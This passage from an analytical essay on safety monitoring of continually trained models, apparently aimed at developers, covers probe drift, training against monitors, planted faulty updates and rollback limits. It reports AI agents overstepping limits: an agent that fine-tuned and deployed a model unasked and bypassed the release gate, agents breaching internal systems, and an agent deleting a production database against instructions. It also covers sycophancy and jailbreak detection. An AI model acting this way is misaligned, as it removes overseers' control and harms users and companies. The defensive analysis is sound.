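Training a new dictionary for each checkpoint also makes features hard to track. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that separately trained dictionaries number their features arbitrarily, so feature 4,974 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 4,974 in the next. A developer with a list of 50 refusal features would have to find them all again. Du and colleagues avoid this by training one dictionary on activations from every checkpoint. In a small Qwen model learning mathematics by reinforcement learning, they found that the changes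 were gradual and mostly affected about ten features, many of them related to formatting.

Their method suits a finished training run better than a live product, because each new update would mean adding to the pool and retraining the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues avoid starting over by passing a dictionary on from one version to the next. But Du and colleagues consider inherited dictionaries badly suited to finding new features, which may matter most in a system like CodeBot.

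### How often to refit

The published evidence is too thin to set a schedule for rechecking internal measurements. Duan found serious losses after a single round of fine-tuning, while Tsatsos found almost none after 800,000 examples. Chopra's dictionary readings had changed considerably by the first measurement, but nobody has established how much worse a dictionary detects harm at a similarity of 0.74. None of these studies followed a safety probe through hundreds of consecutive updates.

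A developer can instead test the probe after each batch of steps and refit it only when it fails. With 300 labelled prompts, half of them harmful, an AUROC of 0.95 has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the test should usually detect a drop of 0.05. At the prices assumed for CodeBot, each test costs about 3 cents. If 43% of updates made a probe stale, as in Duan's LoRA experiments, a product with five batches a day would need about two refits a day at $48 each, which is affordable.

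At the same rate, a million personal adapters would require 430,000 refits a night and cost about $20 million. A developer could check the adapters only if the probes usually still worked after training, as Duan's refusal probes did, or could be repaired automatically at very low cost.

### Small changes that add up

An accurate tool can still miss a slow change, like the refusal signal that fell by 0.1 a night while the alarm was set at 0.5. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives the arithmetic for activations. If *v*ⱼ is the change that update *j* makes to the activation on a fixed prompt, the total drift *e* satisfies

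‖*e*‖² = Σ‖*v*ⱼ‖² + 2 Σ *v*ₐ · *v*_b

where the last sum covers every pair of updates. Suppose each of 100 updates moves the activation by 1. If they all point the same way, the total drift is 100. If they are at right angles to one another, it is 10, and if they oppose one another, it can be close to zero. An alarm for drifts above 5 from the original would go off at the sixth update in the first case and at the 26th in the second.

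Wu trained a 48-layer model on seven tasks, one after another. With LoRA, the updates partly cancelled, so the squared drift in the model's activations was 40% to 56% of the sum of the squared changes from the individual updates. But the drift kept growing, and with one continually trained adapter it reached 97% of the size of the original activations on mathematics prompts. When Wu trained only a separate memory table, the drift reached about 25% after the first task and stayed there.

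Forgetting correlated strongly with drift on each task's own prompts, measured from the checkpoint at which the model had just learned that task (rank correlation 0.85). General drift predicted forgetting poorly. For CodeBot, this suggests measuring how far its activations on malware requests have moved since the version that passed the safety tests, rather than how far they have moved on ordinary code.

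In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far its weights moved towards those of a copy trained on harmful data. As this distance rose from 0 to 6, a safety score for the model's answers fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The score then dropped sharply to below 1.0, even though the weights were moving more slowly. An alarm based on the size of each update would therefore have been least likely to go off when the safety score fell most.

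This is good evidence for tracking accumulated drift, because most of the movement came before most of the damage. But nobody knew beforehand that 6 was a dangerous distance. A behavioural gate with a fixed baseline might also have caught the fall from 5.0 to 4.0.

### Harms that no reference covers

A probe needs examples of the harm it is meant to detect, and TRACE rated backdoored models as safer than clean ones until it had a reference for backdoors. Sparse autoencoders seemed to avoid this problem because they learn features without a list of harms.

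In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors on harmful requests disguised with some jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) and tested them on requests with other jailbreaks. Simple linear probes were nearly perfect on both sets. A detector that used one dictionary feature couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

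A linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one on the activations themselves, so the dictionary had apparently discarded information about harm. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could do about as well as sparse autoencoders even at spotting flaws in datasets.

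In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three found only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), however, describes a training change that improved detection on unfamiliar data in two small models.

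*Position* (2025) argues, much as Nanda does, that dictionaries are best used to discover unknown concepts. This defence is reasonable, and the toxic persona is an example of a useful discovery. But if real dictionaries miss as many features as the artificial tests suggest, they will often have no feature for a new kind of harm. Although an unexpected feature can be a reason to investigate, developers shouldn't treat the absence of one as evidence of safety.

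### What an explanation of a change must provide

Once a tool reports a change, someone has to establish whether it explains the model's behaviour. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, set out ten requirements for this. Suppose Monday's CodeBot complies with 1% of the malware requests in a test, and Tuesday's complies with 12%. A full explanation would need the following:

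| Requirement | For Monday's and Tuesday's CodeBot |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | Give both versions the same prompts and measure them on the same scale |
| Localisation | Identify the layers or components that changed |
| Contrastive relevance | Pick out internal differences that go with the new compliance, not ones also found where behaviour stayed the same |
| Robustness | Get the same result with reworded prompts and repeated training runs |
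| Specificity | Train a placebo copy on similar but harmless data and show that it lacks the change |
| Causal verifiability | Put Monday's activations into Tuesday's version and see whether it refuses again |
| Operability | Find something the developer can act on, such as a group of training examples |
| Onset localisation | Use checkpoints saved overnight to find when the change began |
| Traceability | Keep the data, prompts and settings behind each claim |
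| Clarity and calibrated claims | Explain the result plainly and separate correlations from experimental findings |

A stale probe fails the requirement for aligned measurement. So do two separately fitted dictionaries, unless someone can match their features.

Ciaperoni and colleagues tested their approach on models they had fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice. Before this training, the smallest model recommended urgent care for 29% of 93 emergencies. Harmful training lowered this rate by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval), while a placebo copy trained on correct advice showed no significant change. The two versions differed most in the third-to-last layer. Restoring the original activations in that layer raised the rate by 11.8 points, but restoring them in an early layer had no significant effect.

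They also trained one dictionary on both versions. Of the 20 features that changed most, eight had become less active, and none of those eight was among the 20 most active features in the harmful model. An auditor with only the new version would have missed these suppressed features.

Only onset localisation requires versions from between Monday and Tuesday, and bisection can find the onset if the harm shows up in tests. The standards therefore support careful comparison of two checkpoints more than inspection of every update. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that evaluation isn't enough because tests can't guide a targeted repair or anticipate the next shift. They have a good point about repair, but a deployment gate can reject Tuesday's CodeBot because of the 12% without an explanation of what caused it.

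### Keeping checks out of the training signal

Training a model against an internal monitor can weaken the monitor. A developer therefore needs some checks whose results never affect the rewards or the choice of training data, and may have to keep a measurement out of training even if it could help. *From Weights to Features* (2026), for example, uses a dictionary to limit how much a model's features change as it learns new tasks. If CodeBot's developer did this, stable features would be weak evidence that CodeBot was still safe, because training would have held them steady whatever else changed.

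Check results can also influence training through the developer's decisions. Suppose a check misses 10% of harmful candidates, and the developer adjusts the reward and retrains whenever a candidate fails. If the check's mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten harmful candidates passes. It makes sense to reserve one internal check and one set of behavioural tests for candidates that have passed everything else, and to replace them once they have influenced many training decisions.

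### How behavioural tests age

Behavioural test suites don't need refitting when the weights change, but they have similar problems. Their tests leak into training data, they fall behind as users start asking for new things, and they lack tests for harms their writers haven't imagined.

A suite's average score can also hide changes in areas that an update wasn't meant to affect. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) considers developers who declare before training which inputs an update should affect, and counts the decisions that change outside that area. In the paper's main medical and legal updates, accuracy outside the declared area moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7% to 13% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong. Counting changed decisions requires no labels, because it only compares the two versions' answers.

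Limiting how many decisions an update may change outside its declared area works well for multiple-choice answers but not for open conversation. Processing the prompts in different batches was enough to change the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's open-ended replies. The limits for successive updates also add up. If each update may change 5% of these decisions, four can change up to 20%, and 20 can change all of them. A developer making five updates a day would reach that point in four days, so it would also need to compare each version directly with a fixed baseline.

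Fixed baselines help with both kinds of check, and so does refreshing the tools. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library, measures safety drift as the fall in a model's refusal rate since the original version, averaged over seven benchmarks. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of prompts, which shows whether old problems have returned, and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. The fresh set can show whether a test suite, or a probe's alarm threshold, still suits what users ask.

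### Planting harmful updates

The most direct way to find out whether a check still works is to test it on deliberately harmful updates. The developer would train copies of the current CodeBot on data with a known fault, keep them away from users, and mix them with ordinary candidates without telling the reviewers which are which. Each planted update should have a placebo, as in the medical experiment, so the developer can measure false alarms as well as detections. Running the internal and behavioural checks on the same candidates would also show what each adds to the other.

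A small number of planted updates gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. By the 3/*n* bound, a check that catches all 30 planted updates could still miss 10% of such updates. To detect a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 70%, the developer would need about 60 planted updates early on and another 60 later. If the fall appeared after three weeks of learning, the developer would have a refitting interval for that product, which they can't get from the published studies.

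Some of the planted faults should be of kinds that were not used to build the checks. This can make a large difference, as it did when Nghiem and colleagues withheld datasets from their monitor's training. Even then, someone has to think of each fault before planting it, so the measured detection rate will probably be higher than the rate for harms that arise on their own.

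## When rolling back does not undo the harm

Unlike a planted fault, which the developer keeps away from users, a real fault may get past every check and reach them. Relying on checkpoints then works only if someone notices the bad update soon and restoring the old weights repairs the harm. OpenAI has described two cases in enough detail to show how well this works in practice.

### The update that flattered users

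On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

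The combined model then went through a gate much like CodeBot's. It generally did well on the offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. No test in the gate measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users rather than flattery of ordinary ones.

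The users in the A/B test liked the new answers, so a larger sample would only have made OpenAI more certain of that.

OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report somewhat differently, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. On either account, OpenAI had a warning before the release and gave more weight to the numbers.

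The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, complaints and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. The rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Users had the faulty weights for about four days.

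That is much slower than the half-hour rollback assumed for CodeBot. With a 24-hour rollback, a bad version of CodeBot would stay in use for about 25 hours even if the developer tested after every update, and about 49 hours if it tested after every tenth. Cutting the rollback to half an hour would reduce exposure by about as much as testing ten times as often.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had this fault. But the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. The rollback therefore ended the blatant flattery after four days but left a milder form in the default model. Comparing each update with a fixed baseline is supposed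 to catch this kind of slow drift, but it also requires a test for the trait that is drifting.

Restoring old weights doesn't fix the training process that produced the new ones. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully dealing with sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

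OpenAI also changed its process for approving releases. It added sycophancy tests and promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits block a release, even when the evidence came from a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

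### Whether looking inside would have caught it

An internal check could plausibly have detected this update. Persona vectors exist for flattery, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that even directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, affect sycophancy in open models. Steering with the best of these roles reduced the preference for sycophantic answers 68% as much as a purpose-made direction did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. These results show that researchers can control sycophancy by steering a model's internals, but not that a probe would have detected the problem in GPT-4o.

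But someone would have had to choose to measure sycophancy, and anyone who had thought of that could have written a behavioural test instead. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had such a test in 2022. The fault was also easy to see in the model's answers. A tool that looks for changes without a preset list might have found it. However, ordinary chat training left few readable traces in the experiments by Minder and colleagues, and this update mixed many kinds of data.

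An internal check would have produced a number, which is the strongest point in its favour. OpenAI had numbers supporting the release and only impressions against it, and a large measured shift towards flattery might have been harder to dismiss. A score on a sycophancy test would have served the same purpose. The missing test and the disregarded warning seem enough to explain the failure, so the case is weak evidence for interpretability. It is, however, evidence against assuming that a large set of pre-release tests will catch a fault that millions of people notice within two days.

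### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's models had a harmless habit of mentioning goblins, which lasted for months and continued after a new model replaced the old one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional personality.

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include the word. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and that of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

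With GPT-5.4 the increase was bigger, and OpenAI looked again. It found the cause as follows:

1. Staff checked which users were getting the goblins. Answers in the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblins. That works out at about 78 times as many goblins per response as in the rest.
2. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for being nerdy tended to favour the answers with creatures, in 76.2% of the datasets.
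3. They tracked the words through training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, although only the Nerdy answers had earned the reward.

The habit had therefore spread beyond the personality it came from. It could also spread from one model to another, because OpenAI uses some of its models' answers as training examples. A model that likes goblins writes examples with goblins in them, and a model that trains on those examples becomes more comfortable with the word. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics of the same kind. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

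OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex not to mention them.

A rollback would have been little use here. Putting GPT-5.4 back into service would have removed GPT-5.5's extra goblins, but the next model would have learned them again from the same data. OpenAI also couldn't say for certain which version was the last one without the habit, which may have begun before GPT-5.1.

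The same thing could happen with a dangerous habit. Suppose a bad version of CodeBot inserts a security flaw in 1% of its answers, and a fifth of the next version's training examples come from that version. Then 0.2% of the examples contain the flaw, or 2,000 in a million. TRACE was only moderately good at detecting even harmful shares of 1%. Filtering would also be harder than it was for goblins, because no single word identifies a security flaw. Some traits spread through data that never mentions them, as the preference for cats did through lists of numbers.

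According to OpenAI's account, it found all this from outputs, rewards and data, without examining activations. This favours keeping good records over inspecting the model's internals. The explanation came several months after the first measurement. That delay was reasonable for a habit that looked harmless, but a developer might be equally slow with a harmful habit that also looked harmless at first.

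### An update that no gate saw

In both cases, OpenAI knew that it was updating a model. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular reported experiments in which an AI agent updated a model without being asked to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a system that used two instances of the same open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download). One instance was a coding agent. The other ran an application that the agent had to maintain, which translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented.

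The application scored 0% on test queries at the start. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent could change the application's code, and it also had the model's weights, training tools and the ability to deploy a new version. It concluded that the model was the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the result. The new version replaced both the model behind the application and the model that would power future instances of the agent.

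Agents were more likely to propose training when they had the necessary tools and model weights, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. In further demonstrations, a model updated by an agent learned sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the source. Another such update removed a learned refusal.

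Irregular had made this easy. A model that hasn't learned a new language is a good candidate for training, and many companies wouldn't let a maintenance agent replace a production model. But each of the agent's permissions has an ordinary use, and a company could grant them all without considering what they allow together.

A gate therefore protects CodeBot only from updates that pass through it. If the gate sits at the end of the nightly training run, an agent that writes new weights straight to the server bypasses it, and would also bypass an interpretability check in the same place. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model editing its own weights without a training run, so an agent may not need one. The simplest remedy is to put the check where the server loads the weights. The gate computes a cryptographic fingerprint of every version it approves, and the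 server loads only those versions. For this to work, the agent must be unable to edit the list of fingerprints or the weights already in memory.

A model can also cause harm during testing, before its developer decides whether to release it, and withholding it from users does not prevent that harm. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents exploited a vulnerability in the company's own cybersecurity testing infrastructure weeks before they hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

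### What restoring the weights leaves in place

The harms that outlast a rollback fall into four classes.

**Leaked data.** Suppose CodeBot learns a customer's password from its training data and repeats it to a stranger. Restoring Monday's weights prevents CodeBot from repeating the password again, but the stranger still has it. The customer can change the password, but there is no similar fix for a leaked medical history or trade secret.

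**Actions in the world.** In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The deletion, which included the backups, took nine seconds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, though the company eventually recovered its data. There is no sign that a weight update caused the deletion, but it shows that rolling back a model can do little about an action it has already completed. Insecure code can cause harm more slowly. If CodeBot's bad version wrote a thousand flawed functions before Thursday, they remain in customers' programs until someone finds and fixes them.

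Conversations can do lasting harm too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases don't show that ChatGPT was the cause, and the reporters don't tie them to the four days of the April update. But if a version of a model does contribute to such a crisis, withdrawing it afterwards doesn't undo the harm to that person.

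**Rolling back a model does not remove contaminated training data.** The goblins are one example, and users' reactions to a bad version are another if the developer later trains on them. An assistant's memory causes a similar problem, because notes that a bad version saved remain after the developer restores the old weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that stored content influences what a system retrieves later and can reinforce itself. If the developer rolls CodeBot back from Tuesday's version to Monday's, the restored version will read whatever Tuesday's version wrote and may act on it.

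Replacing the weights on a developer's own servers doesn't recall copies that other people have downloaded or stolen, or models that a competitor has trained on the bad version's answers. Irregular's modified model powered every service and coding agent that shared it, so even within one company, a rollback has to reach all of them.

### What a rollback destroys

A rollback removes good learning along with the bad. If update 600 is the harmful one in the earlier example of a search through 1,024 updates, restoring the checkpoint after update 599 discards 425 updates, or 85 days of learning at five updates a day. Some of those updates may have fixed security faults, so the old version could be more dangerous in other ways.

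A developer with a full log can restore the checkpoint from update 599 and retrain on the later data, leaving out the bad batch. For a product like Cursor's, which is trained on users' reactions to its latest version, this recovers only part of what was lost, because users were reacting to answers from versions that no longer exist. The retrained model is also a new version, so it needs its own tests.

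Users may also object. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a personality they were attached to and that the new model had forgotten their earlier rapport. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that Altman responded by reviving GPT-4o for paying users. GPT-5 was an upgrade, but rolling back a well-liked version could provoke the same reaction. The problem is greatest for a fault like flattery, because the users most affected may also be the most eager to have the flattering version back.

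These losses grow with every update, so a developer has reason to find faults early and may hesitate to roll back when it finds them late. OpenAI's decision to roll back no further than the March version looks like an example of this hesitation. Frequent checks reduce the loss. Storing different parts of what the model learns in separate adapters also helps, because the developer can then restore one without changing the others.

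### Preventing the harm without interpretability

A supporter of checkpoints can reply that the developer should prevent irreversible harm, and that most ways to do this don't involve looking inside the model. The most important is to withhold each update until it has passed its tests. But the sycophantic update had passed its tests, so the developer would also need better ones.

OpenAI has since developed a test, Deployment Simulation, that depends less on someone imagining the right prompt. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the candidate model write a new one. It searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of failure and estimates how often they will occur, then checks the estimate against real traffic after the release. This test would have had a fair chance of exposing GPT-4o's flattery, provided the judges of the answers didn't also favor flattery.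 Because it replaces one answer at a time, it is less likely to reveal how a model affects someone over weeks of conversation, an effect OpenAI admitted it had not fully considered.

Permissions are more dependable than instructions. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent at PocketOS had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked, but ran one anyway after a problem with its credentials. If its account had lacked permission to delete the database, it could not have done so, whatever it intended. Irregular similarly recommends controls on whether an agent may modify a model at all, and on who evaluates and approves the result.

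| Harm | What reduces it without interpretability | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | Removing secrets before training; changing exposed passwords | Private facts that someone has already read |
| Actions in the world | Narrow permissions, human approval for deletions, separate backups | Harm through permitted actions, such as giving advice and writing code |
| Contaminated training data | Recording which version wrote each example and each memory | Faults that spread before anyone suspects that version |
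| Copies held by others | Delaying the release of weights until after a trial period | Copies made before anyone notices the fault |

Interpretability can't reverse the harm that remains in the last column either, but it could prevent some of it if it revealed a fault before release that the tests had missed. For example, screening training data with persona vectors might catch a contaminated batch that a word search would miss.
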